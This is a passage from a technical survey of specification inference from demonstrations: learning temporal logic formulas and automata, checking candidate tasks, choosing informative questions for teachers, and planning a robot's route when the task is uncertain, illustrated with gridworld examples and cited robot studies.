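*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes that every demonstration completes the task at a cost no more than 1 + *δ* times the lowest possible. Any route that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + *δ* must therefore violate the task.

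Suppose the demonstrator takes ten steps to dry off and recharge, although a six-step route leads straight from the water to yellow. If *δ* is 0.25, no successful route can take fewer than 10/1.25 = 8 steps, so the six-step route must be a failure. The observer gets a labelled failure without anyone demonstrating one. If *δ* is 0.7, the minimum falls to 5.9 steps, and the observer can't tell whether the six-step route is a failure.

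The search starts with the shortest formulas. If it finds a route that satisfies the current formula at too low a cost, it labels that route a failure and tries again. These labels follow from the assumption about cost. DISS also labels routes that the demonstrator passed up, but it guesses the labels and can reverse them.

The method can also learn where a region begins and ends. If a path bends where a straight line would be more efficient, the bend must come from a boundary or a required visit. In a test with a robot arm, the method learned a four-part task from two human demonstrations in virtual reality: press the tap button, then grasp the cup, then deliver it, and keep it level once grasped. The bound was *δ* = 0.7, and the search took three rounds of about 30 minutes.

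Chou and colleagues prove that the search returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, provided that such a formula exists in their language and the planner always finds a better route when there is one. The planner they use for complicated robots doesn't meet the second condition. A failed demonstration would also break the method, because every demonstration has to satisfy the formula.

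### Learning automata under a safety rule

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, also assume that every demonstration succeeds. They learn a *probabilistic automaton*, which accepts or rejects sequences and also gives each transition a probability. These probabilities describe how often the demonstrator chose each way of doing the task, not how certain the observer is about the task. Watanabe and colleagues interpret these frequencies as the demonstrator's preferences.

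The algorithm first arranges the demonstrations in a tree, in which two sequences share a branch until they differ. It then merges points in the tree that have similar continuations, so that the resulting automaton also accepts sequences nobody demonstrated. Merging too much can make the automaton accept unsafe sequences. Watanabe and colleagues therefore run a second automaton for a known safety rule alongside the tree, and merge two points only if the safety automaton is in the same state at both. They prove that the learned automaton never accepts a sequence that breaks the rule, as long as no demonstration breaks it.

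They tried this on the five demonstrations from which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had inferred the drying rule in 95 seconds. Even without a safety rule, merging took less than 0.01 seconds and produced the rule that the robot must dry off before it recharges. It also added a false requirement to recharge immediately after drying, because the robot did so in every demonstration where it visited a drying tile.

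The result depended on a setting for how readily to merge. Raising it from 0.4 to 4 removed the lava and drying rules from the automaton, leaving only the requirement that the robot reach a charging station. Supplying a safety rule restored them, but that rule already required the robot to avoid lava and not to recharge while wet. How to choose the setting remains an open problem. The method is a good choice when an operator knows the prohibitions and wants to learn the rest of the task, but it isn't guaranteed to discover an unknown prohibition.

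### Bounds compared with probabilities

The demonstrator who wrongly thought the corridor was locked shows the main difference between the two approaches. Its detour succeeded 15 percentage points less often than the corridor would have. If the shortfall is limited to 0.2, both "recharge" and "visit brown, then recharge" remain possible, and any number of detours leaves their relative probabilities at their prior values. The random-error model, by contrast, gave the brown rule a probability near 1. If the limit is 0.1, a single known policy of taking the detour would permanently rule out the true task.

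When a method only bounds the demonstrator's errors, repeated demonstrations add no information once the observer knows the demonstrator's policy. This limits the harm from systematic mistakes, but it also prevents the observer from becoming more confident when the repeated choices are good evidence.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and colleagues | Labelled successes and failures, and a limit on recording errors | The shortest formula that fits a possible version of enough traces | One formula |
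| Kim and colleagues | Dynamics, policies and a limit for each demonstrator | The true reward stays in the set if the limits are right | A set of rewards, from which the observer chooses one |
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | Dynamics and demonstrations, which may fail | None for finding the true formula | Several formulas that trade fit against length |
| Chou and colleagues | Dynamics, successful demonstrations and a limit on excess cost | The shortest consistent formula, given a complete planner | One formula |
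| Watanabe and colleagues | Successful demonstrations and a safety rule | No accepted sequence breaks the safety rule | One probabilistic automaton |
| Bayesian specification inference | Dynamics, demonstrations, which may fail, a prior and an error model | Correct probabilities if the prior and the error model are right | Candidate specifications with probabilities |

The Bayesian approach best suits the six unlabelled demonstrations in Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's experiment, one of which failed. The methods of Chou and colleagues and of Watanabe and colleagues would have to treat the failure as a success. Fahim and colleagues' method would need labels, and Kim and colleagues' method would need someone to supply the memory for the drying rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method could use the data as they are, but it would not give the observer probabilities for the competing tasks.

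## Testing the result, asking for more evidence and acting on it

A search returns its best candidate even when every candidate is bad, so the observer should check the result before a robot acts on it. It makes sense to start with the checks that take only a little more calculation, because others need a new layout or another person's time.

### Checking the leading candidate

The inferred task should at least explain the demonstrations better than the task "any behaviour counts as success". A demonstrator with that task acts at random, so it scores zero, and a candidate with a negative score explains the demonstrations worse. In the experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, the true task scored 27 nats. But the comparison should include the prior. A four-state automaton for the true task (ignoring the step limit) takes 36 bits, or 25 nats, to describe, so under a description-length prior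 the true task leads by only 2 nats, or about 8 to 1. "Avoid lava and recharge" scored 4 nats but takes 10 bits, or 7 nats, so it falls behind. If every candidate falls behind, the demonstrator may have been acting at random, the true task may be missing from the candidate class, or the observer's map may be wrong. The non-causal score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues measures an information gain over random actions and can't be negative, so this check is useless with that score unless a prior is included.

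A candidate that just lists the demonstrated traces also beats random actions easily. To detect such a candidate, the observer can set one demonstration aside, infer the task from the others and measure how surprising the missing one is. Under random actions, a ten-step demonstration with four possible moves at each step has a surprise of 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 nats. The true task leads random actions by 27 nats over six demonstrations, so its surprise is about 9.4 nats per demonstration on average. If the candidate is "exactly these five traces", with an assumed success rate of 99%, a sixth trace that isn't on the list is about 100 times less probable than under random actions, so its surprise rises to 18.5 nats.

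This check misses habits. If the demonstrator always recharges at the same yellow tile, the demonstration set aside will end there too, and "recharge at that tile" will predict it very well. Setting aside all the demonstrations from one starting tile, or from one person, is therefore better than setting aside demonstrations at random.

The observer should also vary the rationality coefficient and the prior. In the earlier example, the demonstrator chose a long, safe route over a short one beside the lava in all ten demonstrations. With a coefficient of 20, these choices favour the false rule "never step next to lava" over the true task by only 2.4 to 1. With a coefficient of 5, the modelled demonstrator is less careful and would take the short route about a third of the time under the true task, so the same ten choices favour the false rule by 75 to 1. With a coefficient of 50, the two tasks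 are almost tied. A prior of ten to one for the true task, which is simpler, would reverse the order at 20 and 50 but not at 5. The 75 to 1 ratio therefore comes largely from an assumption about how careful the demonstrator is.

If several candidates remain, the observer needs to know whether they differ. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a search for the shortest trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects. The search works through both formulas one step at a time, tracks what each still requires, and stops at the first such trace. For the plain task and the drying task, that trace would be "blue, yellow". If the search runs out of new combinations of remaining requirements without finding such a trace, the two formulas describe the same task.

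The search can also follow the environment's transitions, so it considers only traces that could happen there. In a simulated taxi world, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are satisfied by the same possible traces, because a passenger who isn't in the taxi can't be delivered.

Random test runs are a poor substitute for this search. One version of Roy and Huang's learner compared its formula with only three rivals at a time and stopped with a wrong formula in 135 runs in simulated environments. Sixty random test runs exposed 3 of these 135 errors, and 300 exposed 21. The undetected formulas misclassified at most 0.2% of random runs. Even such a low error rate can matter, because a robot pursuing a goal may spend most of its time in situations that random actions rarely reach.

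The check that takes the most effort is to change the environment, plan again from the formula and have someone who knows the task judge the new behaviour. A test like this would have caught the learned reward that led an agent through lava once a charging tile was gone. The traces on which the leading candidate formulas disagree are a good guide to which layouts to try.

### Tasks that stay tied

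No amount of computation can distinguish two tasks that call for the same behaviour in the observed environment, such as tasks with and without the drying rule in a world without water. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations.

Suppose a room has no red tiles, and the observer gives "recharge" a prior of 70% and "recharge and avoid lava" a prior of 30%. Any demonstration in this room is equally likely under both tasks, so after a thousand demonstrations the posterior is still 70% to 30%, and the observer has learned nothing about whether the task includes avoiding lava.

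Now let the demonstrator work in a second room, where a strip of lava lies across the direct route to yellow. If touching lava doesn't matter, the direct route succeeds 99% of the time. A detour around the strip sometimes takes too long and succeeds only 75% of the time. With a coefficient of 10, a demonstrator that only wants to recharge takes the detour with probability

1/(1 + exp(10 × (0.99 − 0.75))) = 1/(1 + e²·⁴) ≈ 8.3%

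A demonstrator that has to avoid lava takes the detour almost every time. After one demonstration of the detour, multiplying each task's prior probability by the probability of the detour under that task gives 0.7 × 0.083 = 0.058 for "recharge" and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for "recharge and avoid lava". The probability of the lava rule therefore rises from 30% to 84%. If the demonstrator crosses the strip instead, it falls below 0.1%.

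The detour in the new layout has to lower the demonstrator's chance of success substantially. If the detour succeeded 95% of the time, a demonstrator that didn't mind lava would still take it in 40% of attempts, and the same demonstration would raise the probability of the lava rule only to 52%. The calculation also assumes that the demonstrator can see the lava and knows about both routes.

### Choosing the next question

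Building a new room is a lot of work, and sending anyone near real lava is a bad idea. It is often easier to describe a trace and ask whether it would count as a success. Suppose a robot is standing in water and three candidates remain:

| Candidate | Posterior | "Blue, yellow" | "Blue, red, brown, yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 45% | Success | Success |
| Dry off, then recharge | 35% | Failure | Success |
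| Dry off, then recharge, and never touch red | 20% | Failure | Failure |

The *expected information* of a question is the entropy of the posterior before the answer minus the average entropy after it. If the answer is always correct and is either yes or no, this simplifies to

−*s* ln *s* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the total probability of the candidates that accept the trace. It is highest, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, when *s* is one half.

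For "blue, yellow", *s* is 0.45 and the expected information is 0.69 nats. For "blue, red, brown, yellow", *s* is 0.8 and the expected information is 0.50 nats. All three candidates accept "blue, brown, yellow", so asking about that trace would provide no information. By this measure, the observer should ask about "blue, yellow".

People sometimes answer wrongly. If 10% of answers are wrong, the expected information of "blue, yellow" falls from 0.69 to 0.36 nats, so the observer would need about two questions to learn as much as one reliable answer would provide.

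### Asking for labels

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah and colleagues have the robot perform the execution whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%, and the teacher says whether it was acceptable. In the earlier example, the robot had not determined whether the plate had to come before the bowl. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both candidates, and placing the fork violates both, so neither would be informative. The robot instead places only the bowl. To plan such an execution, Shah and colleagues run the candidates' automata together, find the final state with an acceptance probability closest to 50%, and reward the robot for reaching it.

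They tested this on simulated tasks with two demonstrations and one to six questions, using 200 hidden tasks for each number of questions. The robot's beliefs matched the true task better when it asked questions than when it received the same number of extra demonstrations, although it was about equally confident in both cases.

In a study with 27 participants, each person taught a robot to set a table by giving two demonstrations and answering three questions. The robot then set the table three times for each participant and made no mistakes, yet its most probable formula was exactly right for only 16 of the 27. Planning with its whole posterior over formulas, instead of only the most probable one, helped the robot avoid mistakes. Correct behaviour in the setting where the robot learned the task is therefore weak evidence that the formula is correct.

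Roy and Huang's learner starts from labels alone. It keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far, compares its current choice with a rival, and asks the teacher to label a trace on which the two disagree. Either answer rules out one of the two, along with every other formula that misclassifies the trace. When the learner went through all the rivals, it identified all 36 hidden formulas in every run. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more when any trace was allowed and 2.5 more in simulated environments, with up to 5.1 million candidates.

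The teacher could also give hints, such as saying that a required event was missing. Correct hints reduced the average number of labels by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no harm if the learner used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first. If it used them to exclude formulas, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%, depending on the kind of hint and the setting.

These results are impressive, but they depend on a simulated teacher that never mislabels a trace and on a size limit set just above the size of the true formula. A single wrong label would permanently remove the true task from the candidates. Shah and colleagues also assume perfect assessments from the teacher, although in their method a contrary answer only makes a candidate less probable. An observer who already has a posterior from demonstrations could combine the two approaches, using Roy and Huang's search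 to find the question and Bayes' rule to weigh the answer.

### Asking the demonstrator

Besides asking for labels that show whether a trace is acceptable, the observer can ask how the demonstrator would behave. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab and colleagues look for two histories that end on the same tile and split the remaining reward machines roughly in half, with one half putting the demonstrator in the same memory state after both histories and the other half putting it in different ones. If the demonstrator's action probabilities differ after the two histories, the first half must be wrong. If they are the same, the observer can't rule out any machines, because a demonstrator can behave identically in two memory states.

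On the patrol task with 16 tiles, 1,152 candidates fitted all histories of up to six steps, and 36 of them were the true machine with its parts renamed. Shehab and colleagues then made the histories one step longer at a time and asked about at most 250 pairs at each length. When they used a sample of 200 candidates to choose the pairs, they narrowed the list to the 36 correct versions in 96.6% of 30 trials by the time the histories were 13 steps long. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 candidates remained.

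Asking selectively also reduced memory use from 24.8 GB, for the 414 million pairs in the exhaustive search, to 0.15 GB, for 292,000 pairs. The running time fell only from roughly two hours to one, because solving the initial problem with six-step histories took most of the time.

The method still needs exact action probabilities, which a person can't supply. Estimating them is slow, because reliably distinguishing a probability of 50% from one of 60% takes about 400 observations after each history. The method is better suited to a demonstrator that is a program.

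A request for new demonstrations is easier for people to answer. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes the laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. In their model, the probability of a demonstration *ξ* is proportional to

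exp(Σ *β*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ(*ξ*))

where *f*ᵢ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, *w*ᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and *β*ᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product *β*ᵢ*w*ᵢ affects behaviour, so the demonstrations can't distinguish indifference from inattention.

The robot therefore looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It learns how much variation to expect by using simulated demonstrators who either pursue a feature or ignore it, and a language model removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it gives each feature more weight in the set where the person was presumably paying attention to it.

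In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the reward better than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. They measured the change in the quality of the learned reward on a scale where 1 covers the full range of possible trajectories. Naming the unclear feature improved the reward by 0.021. Asking for more demonstrations without an explanation worsened it by 0.018, and showing people what the robot had learned so far worsened it by 0.016.

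The differences were statistically significant but small. The robot always named the right feature, and Merker and colleagues told participants beforehand that all four features mattered. The study therefore shows that an explanation can direct people's attention, but it doesn't test whether the method can recognise someone who really doesn't care about the laptop.

### Acting while the task is uncertain

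Sooner or later, the robot has to act, often before anyone has settled what the task is. Return to the robot in the water, with its three candidates. Suppose it can take three routes, with these chances of success under each candidate:

| Route | Recharge (45%) | Dry off, then recharge (35%) | Also never touch red (20%) | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to yellow | 98% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
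| Across red to brown, then yellow | 90% | 90% | 0% | 72% |
| Around red to brown, then yellow | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A robot that follows the most probable specification goes straight to yellow, although there is a 55% probability that it has to dry off first. A robot that maximises its expected probability of success crosses the red tile. If the robot must try to satisfy every candidate with a posterior above 10%, it goes around the red tile, because only that route can satisfy all three.

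None of these rules is right for every situation. Maximising expected success treats all failures alike, whether the robot runs out of time or falls into lava. Suppose touching lava when the task forbids it lowers the outcome's value by an extra *c*, where a success is worth 1. Crossing red is worth 0.72 − 0.2*c* and going around is worth 0.60, so the robot should go around whenever *c* is more than 0.6. If the lava would destroy the robot, *c* is surely higher than that. But someone has to supply *c*, because a specification doesn't include it.

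A threshold protects against rare disasters without such a number, but its result depends on how the observer divides the candidates. If the 20% for the lava rule were split between two slightly different versions at 10% each, neither would be above the threshold, and the robot would cross the red tile. A threshold also doesn't determine what to do when two candidates above it conflict.

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) compares four ways of acting on a posterior over formulas. One is to follow the most probable formula. Another, called minimum regret, gives each formula a reward of 1 for satisfaction and −1 for violation and weights these by probability, which amounts to maximising expected success. A third, the chance-constrained rule, keeps the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − *δ*, drops the rest and maximises the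 weighted reward. This is less strict than the threshold rule above. With *δ* = 0.1, it would keep all three of the robot's candidate formulas and still send the robot across the red tile.

Their maximum coverage rule satisfies as many formulas as possible and ignores the probabilities. In one example, two formulas with probabilities of 5% and 15% are compatible with each other but not with a third, with a probability of 80%. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas instead of the probable one. Shah and colleagues recommend this rule when the formulas come from different experts, whose requirements might all matter. It makes little sense when the formulas are competing guesses about one person's task.

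They tested the other three rules on the dinner table task, using a posterior inferred from 30 demonstrations. The posterior contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. The robot had to place eight objects, and 6,720 orders were correct.

| Rule | Formulas used | Violations in 20 robot runs | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
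| Most probable formula | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, *δ* = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, *δ* = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Expected success | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula left out a required ordering, so the robot broke that ordering in about half of the simulated runs. Adding two more formulas almost eliminated the violations. With all 25 formulas, however, the combined automaton grew from 193 states to 3,025, and the robot used fewer than a third of the correct orders because it also obeyed rules that weren't part of the task.

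This is good evidence against relying on the single best formula, at least when the posterior is spread out. But setting a dinner table favours hedging, because placing the fork earlier than necessary does no harm. If the task for the robot in the water was only to recharge, taking a route that satisfies all three candidates lowers the chance of success from 98% to 60%.

The robot could also ask a question before it moves. Without one, its best expected success is 72%. Suppose it asks whether "blue, red, brown, yellow" would be acceptable. If the answer is yes, which has a probability of 80%, it crosses red and succeeds 90% of the time. If the answer is no, it goes around and succeeds 60% of the time. Its overall chance of success is

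0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%

Asking about "blue, yellow" is more informative, but it raises the chance of success only to 77%. A yes would let the robot go straight to yellow, which is only slightly better than drying off first. A no would leave it unsure about the red tile, which affects its choice of route much more. Asking about "blue, yellow" is therefore better for an observer who wants to learn the task for later use, but a robot about to move should ask about the red tile. A method that selects questions only by label uncertainty would choose the wrong one for that robot.
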